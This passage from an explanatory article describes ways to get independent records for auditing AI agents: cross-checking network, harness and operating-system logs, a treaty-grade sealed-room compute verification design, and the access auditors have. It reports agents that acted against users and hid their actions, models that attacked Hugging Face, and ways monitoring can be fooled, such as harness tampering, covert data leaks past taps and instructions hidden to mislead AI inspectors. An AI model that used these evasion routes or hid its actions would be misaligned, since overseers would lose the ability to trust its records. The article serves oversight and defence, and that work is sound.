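In another case, Holmwood added a tool that did nothing except report success. The network record and the harness log both showed a successful action, but the operating system's record showed that no command had run. In a third case, the operating system recorded 27 program starts that were missing from the other two records. Holmwood had triggered one of them, and the harness had started the other 26 as part of its own operation.

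Holmwood also altered the harness. Comparing the log with the network traffic exposed the change when it affected only the log. But when the change affected the command just before it ran, the log matched the traffic and both showed the wrong file, so only the operating system's record correctly showed which file the agent had touched.

The cases were contrived and involved one product, and the work comes from a security vendor with an interest in this kind of monitoring. Operating-system records are also hard to use. One session with a single command produced about 900 events, and Holmwood had to plant a marker in each command to match it across the three records. The capture covered only program starts, so it would have missed a file changed by a program that was already running.

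All three records came from the same computer, and Holmwood assumed an attacker with full access to it. Such an attacker could probably tamper with the operating system's record too. Sending each record to a different machine as it is made would help, and so would putting the network recorder on separate hardware.

The best outside record sometimes belongs to the target of an attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's logs didn't depend on OpenAI's staff, keys or software, although a target can record only what reaches its own systems.

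### Checks between parties that distrust each other's chips

Outside capture is much harder when the two sides are rival governments that suspect each other's hardware. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design for this case. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

The design assumes an agreement between countries such as the US and China, with rules like a ban on running unapproved models. The *prover* operates the data centre, and the *verifier* wants evidence that the prover is following the rules. The prover might cheat, and the verifier might use the inspection to steal model weights or customers' data.

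Both sides rely heavily on physical security. They monitor who enters the building, which devices those people touch and how the cables run. Sensors check for suspicious radio or sound signals. The prover's servers must have no way to communicate with the outside except over links that the verifier has tapped. The system then works as follows:

1. A simple device on each link, called a tap, copies the traffic and hashes it in small groups, without interpreting the contents.
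2. An optical splitter sends the same hashes to both sides. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The prover keeps the traffic, or enough information to reproduce it.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three computers in the room check the data against the hashes, run the model again and look for violations. The prover trusts one of these computers, the verifier another and a third party the third. They come from different suppliers.
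6. The room releases a result only if the computers agree. A disagreement leads to an investigation.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The only parts both must trust are simple ones with no digital logic, such as the optical splitter. A common type of splitter is just glass fibres fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

Each side can also use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust. A small, trusted device gives the chip the input but not the output that the prover claimed, so the chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chip's output with the claimed one. This works only if recomputation can give exactly the same result. Cankaya argues that it can if the prover records details such as how many requests the server processed together, and has demonstrated this with a model of 4 billion parameters.

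Random sampling limits how many workloads the verifier has to check. If 0.1% of workloads break the rules, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however large the data centre is. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya estimates that 100 processors in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that violations made up less than 0.028% of requests.

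A failed check is harder to interpret, because it could come from cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate failures. They would also have to limit how many they allow, since a rigged device could leak one bit of information each time it blocked a result.

The three computers have independent operators, keys and hardware, but they all rely on the same taps. If the prover smuggles data past the taps, for example over a power line, none of the three will detect it. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below about a thousand bits per second, because stopping them completely is much harder.

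Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and invites experts to find its faults. Nobody has built the hard-wired device that would remove hidden signals from network traffic, and engineers still need to test the taps against attack. It is also unclear how to install and power the equipment securely. Looking for forbidden uses of a model would probably require AI inspectors, which a prover might mislead with instructions hidden in the data. If all three computers used the same inspector, they would all make the same mistakes.

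### Where the auditor stands

Most auditors work without taps or sealed rooms, so their independence depends on the access that a developer gives them.

| The auditor's position | What the auditor can check | What still depends on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads what the developer sends | Whether the documents are consistent | Which documents the developer chose, and whether anyone edited them |
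| Receives written assurances | Whether other evidence contradicts them | Whether the assurances are true |
| Queries the model | Its behaviour on questions the auditor chose | Whether it is the same model the developer uses or sells |
| Works inside the company | How staff create and select records | Whether the auditor can see all the relevant systems |

For its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR had written assurances from OpenAI about access to the model's reasoning. An assurance like this is useful because it commits the company to a specific statement that could damage its reputation if false. But it doesn't give the auditor a second channel, because the same company supplies both the reasoning and the statement about it.

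An auditor who queries the model gets new evidence that no employee has selected. But this evidence shows only how the model responds to the auditor's questions, not what its agents have already done inside the company.

According to The Decoder, METR argues that after serious incidents, independent investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining the model without parts of the data to find what caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

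For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents tried to hide what they had done. The report can't show how many incidents went unrecorded.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators from outside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The outside investigators at OpenAI had to request their data, whereas an embedded evaluator could examine records before anyone had selected them for an investigation, and could ask the engineers who made the records what was missing.

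An embedded evaluator could still depend on the company for almost everything in the first table. If the company provides the computer, the login, the search tool and the AI analyst, a single fault or manager's decision could affect all the evaluator's evidence. The promise would be much more valuable if evaluators could bring their own tools, choose their own samples, store hashes outside the company and publish their findings without its approval. It also matters who pays them and who can end their access.

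### Secrecy, privacy and cost

The most independent auditor would have a full copy of the model and its records on separate machines. That copy would be a target for thieves because it could contain weights that were expensive to train, customers' private conversations, and working attack code. A laboratory therefore has good reasons to refuse to provide one, even if it has nothing to hide.

Cankaya proposes bringing the auditor's computers to the data and letting only hashes and short results leave. This protects secrets but requires guards, sealed rooms and duplicate equipment. Cankaya thinks the added cost should be below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. That might be acceptable for a treaty between rival powers but would be excessive for most commercial audits.

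A cheaper arrangement would leave the records with the laboratory and have a witness store their hashes every day. The auditor could then read a random sample on the premises, using outside software. The laboratory would still control what entered the records.

A developer checking the login code can get a second channel more easily by running the tests again on a clean machine, using a copy of the test folder that the agent had no permission to edit. This usually takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on the agent's harness, its log or its closing message. But if the same model wrote both the code and the tests, both may omit the case of an empty password, so a person should write that test.
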